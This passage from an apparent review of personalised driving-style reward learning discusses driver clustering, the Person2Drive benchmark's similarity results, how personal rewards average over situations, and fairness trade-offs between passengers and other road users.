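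To check the result, Sheng and colleagues learned a reward from the driver's remaining data and noted which cluster it was closest to. With fewer than six stretches, the program picked the right cluster less than 60% of the time. Its best result was 85.7%, or six of seven drivers, so one more mistake would have reduced it to 71%. These percentages measure only whether the program chose the right cluster, and even a correctly assigned driver gets that cluster's average reward, which may differ considerably from their own.

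### The Person2Drive benchmark

Person2Drive is the largest of these tests with repeated drives. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) built it in *Driving Like Yourself* to personalise end-to-end driving models. Fifty people drove for a total of 55 hours in the CARLA simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone drove the same four one-kilometre routes, two of them eight times and the other two twice.

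The researchers describe a drive by a style vector of ten numbers, which they chose from a longer list because those ten varied most between drivers. They rescale the numbers separately for each route, so that a fast road does not make everyone look aggressive. They then compare two sets of vectors $X$ and $Y$ by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{1}{1+\text{MMD}}.$$

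The function $k$ is near 1 for two similar vectors and near 0 for two very different ones, and the bars denote averages. If the two sets are alike, the terms cancel and the similarity is 1.

Drives by the same person had a similarity of 0.941 (a discrepancy of about 0.06), while drives by different people had a similarity of 0.681 (a discrepancy of about 0.47). Each person's drives were therefore much more alike than drives by different people. But selecting the numbers that vary most between people makes this result more likely, and repeating a route in a simulator leaves out most of what changes between ordinary trips.

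Dong and colleagues then personalised a driving model. They trained a small neural network to compute style vectors from trajectories, and used it to adjust the last part of the driving model until the model's trajectories had style vectors like the driver's.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A driver and the untuned model | 0.665 |
| A driver and the model tuned to that driver | 0.680 |
| Two different drivers | 0.681 |
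| Two sets of drives by the same driver | 0.941 |

The improvement was statistically significant but small. It occurred for 84% of drivers on one route and 76% on the other. Tuning closed about 5% of the gap between the untuned model and the driver's consistency with themselves. The tuned model was about as similar to its driver as a randomly chosen human driver would be.

Models tuned to different people became distinct, with similarities to each other of 0.638 on one route and 0.672 on the other. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the models captured individual behaviour. However, models can differ without matching their drivers, and the paper does not report how similar two models would be if both were tuned separately to the same person.

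Some of the gain in similarity may not come from personalization. After tuning, the driving score on these routes rose from 58.2 to 70.1, which suggests the model also learned to handle the routes better. Tuning one model on all 50 drivers together would show how much of the gain in similarity came from this. The researchers instead compared their method with models tuned to aggressive, normal or conservative driving. Those models had similarity scores between 0.613 and 0.617, below even the untuned model, so they are a poor test of named profiles or pooled training.

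In a separate preference study with 50 participants, 76% preferred the personalised model to the untuned one on one route, and 72% did on the other. Because the comparison was with an untuned model, it is again unclear how much of the benefit came from tuning to the individual.

### When a personal reward is still an average

A reward fitted to one person still pools data from that person's different moods, trips and roads. If a driver takes four seconds to change lanes on the way to work and six at the weekend, the calculation at the start gives her a 4.5-second lane change every day. Calling the reward "personal" makes this problem easy to miss, because the data include no other drivers.

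A person's driving can change with the situation even within one stretch of road. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a motorist in the right-hand lane of a motorway who drives differently before a merging lane joins, while it joins, and afterwards. The survey suggests learning several rewards for such a driver. Experiments with passengers and commuters are consistent with this. Basu's participants changed their preferences from task to task, and the drivers in Schwager's study corrected the car in some bends but not in similar ones.

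A reward learned from a person's driving can also reflect their usual traffic rather than their preferences. One of the four clusters that Sheng and colleagues found favours low speeds and short following distances, which they describe as the usual strategy in heavy traffic. Some drivers in this cluster may commute on crowded roads. A car that learned this reward would still follow closely on a quiet motorway, where the driver might have left a larger gap. Sheng and colleagues also assume that each car had one driver, so a couple who shared a car would have produced a single "personal" reward.

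Adding random variation to a personal model does not necessarily solve this. Zhou and colleagues fitted such variation separately for each driver and predicted runs left out of the fit. Even with the best of their four fitting methods, bands meant to contain 90% of a run contained only 42%. They attribute the shortfall partly to errors in the underlying model that added noise could not correct.

A developer can instead fit separate rewards for commuting and leisure, or for heavy and light traffic, but each split leaves less data per reward. The developer can apply the hierarchical formula again here, so that the car would start from the person's overall average in a new situation, just as it starts from the population average for a new person. The car would still need to know which situation it is in. Its sensors can detect traffic, but the passenger may have to tell it that they are late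 for a train.

### Shared cars, robotaxis and other road users

Passengers who share a car can disagree even when each has an accurate personal reward. Suppose the calm rider and the brisk rider travel together. The table shows each rider's loss, in seconds of their own time, compared with the lane change they would choose alone.

| Rule for choosing the lane change | Duration (s) | Loss to brisk rider | Loss to calm rider |
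|---|---|---|---|
| Match their average squared jerk | 4.5 | 0.14 | 2.44 |
| Take the midpoint | 5.0 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Make their losses equal | 5.1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Minimise their total loss | 5.4 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The pooled fit is by far the worst of these compromises, with a total loss of 2.57 seconds compared with 1.01 for the best. It is meant to reproduce average behaviour, which is different from satisfying the people in the car.

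The other rules involve a choice about fairness that driving data cannot settle. Minimising the total loss treats a second of one person's time as equal to a second of another's, although one may be in more of a hurry. It also favours the majority. With three brisk riders and one calm rider, the total is lowest for a lane change of just under five seconds, which raises the calm rider's loss to 0.89. Equalising the losses protects a passenger who is easily upset by rough driving, but it also rewards anyone who exaggerates their discomfort.

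A robotaxi often has to choose a driving style without knowing its passenger. If a new rider is equally likely to be calm or brisk, a 5.4-second lane change minimizes the expected loss, for the same reason as with two passengers. With these rewards, the default should be calmer than the midpoint, because a lane change that is too quick lowers the calm rider's reward more than one that is too slow lowers the brisk rider's. An operator could link later feedback to the rider's account, but people also book rides for their parents or travel with children, who may not like the account holder's style.

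A good default may be enough for much of the trip. In the DLR experiment on overtaking, adapting to the driver helped little when the lane was free, and most of the benefit came when a fast car was approaching from behind. In that situation, a passenger's preference also affects someone outside the car.

Suppose the passenger's car moves into the overtaking lane at 30 m/s, in front of a car travelling at 35 m/s. If the gap is 25 metres and the driver behind wants to keep at least 10 metres, they have to brake at about 0.8 m/s². If the gap is only 15 metres, that rises to 2.5 m/s². The passenger saves a few seconds by not waiting, but the braking is uncomfortable for the driver behind.

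Huang, Wu and Lv include a feature for how much a manoeuvre makes others brake. Removing it raised the error of the personal rewards from 2.07 to 2.20 metres and that of the general reward from 2.68 to 3.41 metres, in line with the earlier result for a courtesy term. But the learned weight on this feature differed between drivers, and a car that copied an inconsiderate driver's weight would be inconsiderate too. A passenger's feedback also contains no information about how much the driver behind minds having to brake.

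This is a reason not to personalise some weights. Huang, Wu and Lv fix the penalty for collisions instead of learning it, and Sheng and colleagues keep a minimum distance as a separate constraint. Developers could likewise use the same weight or limit for every passenger when accounting for the braking forced on others. The brisk rider could still have a four-second lane change, but only when the gap behind is large enough.
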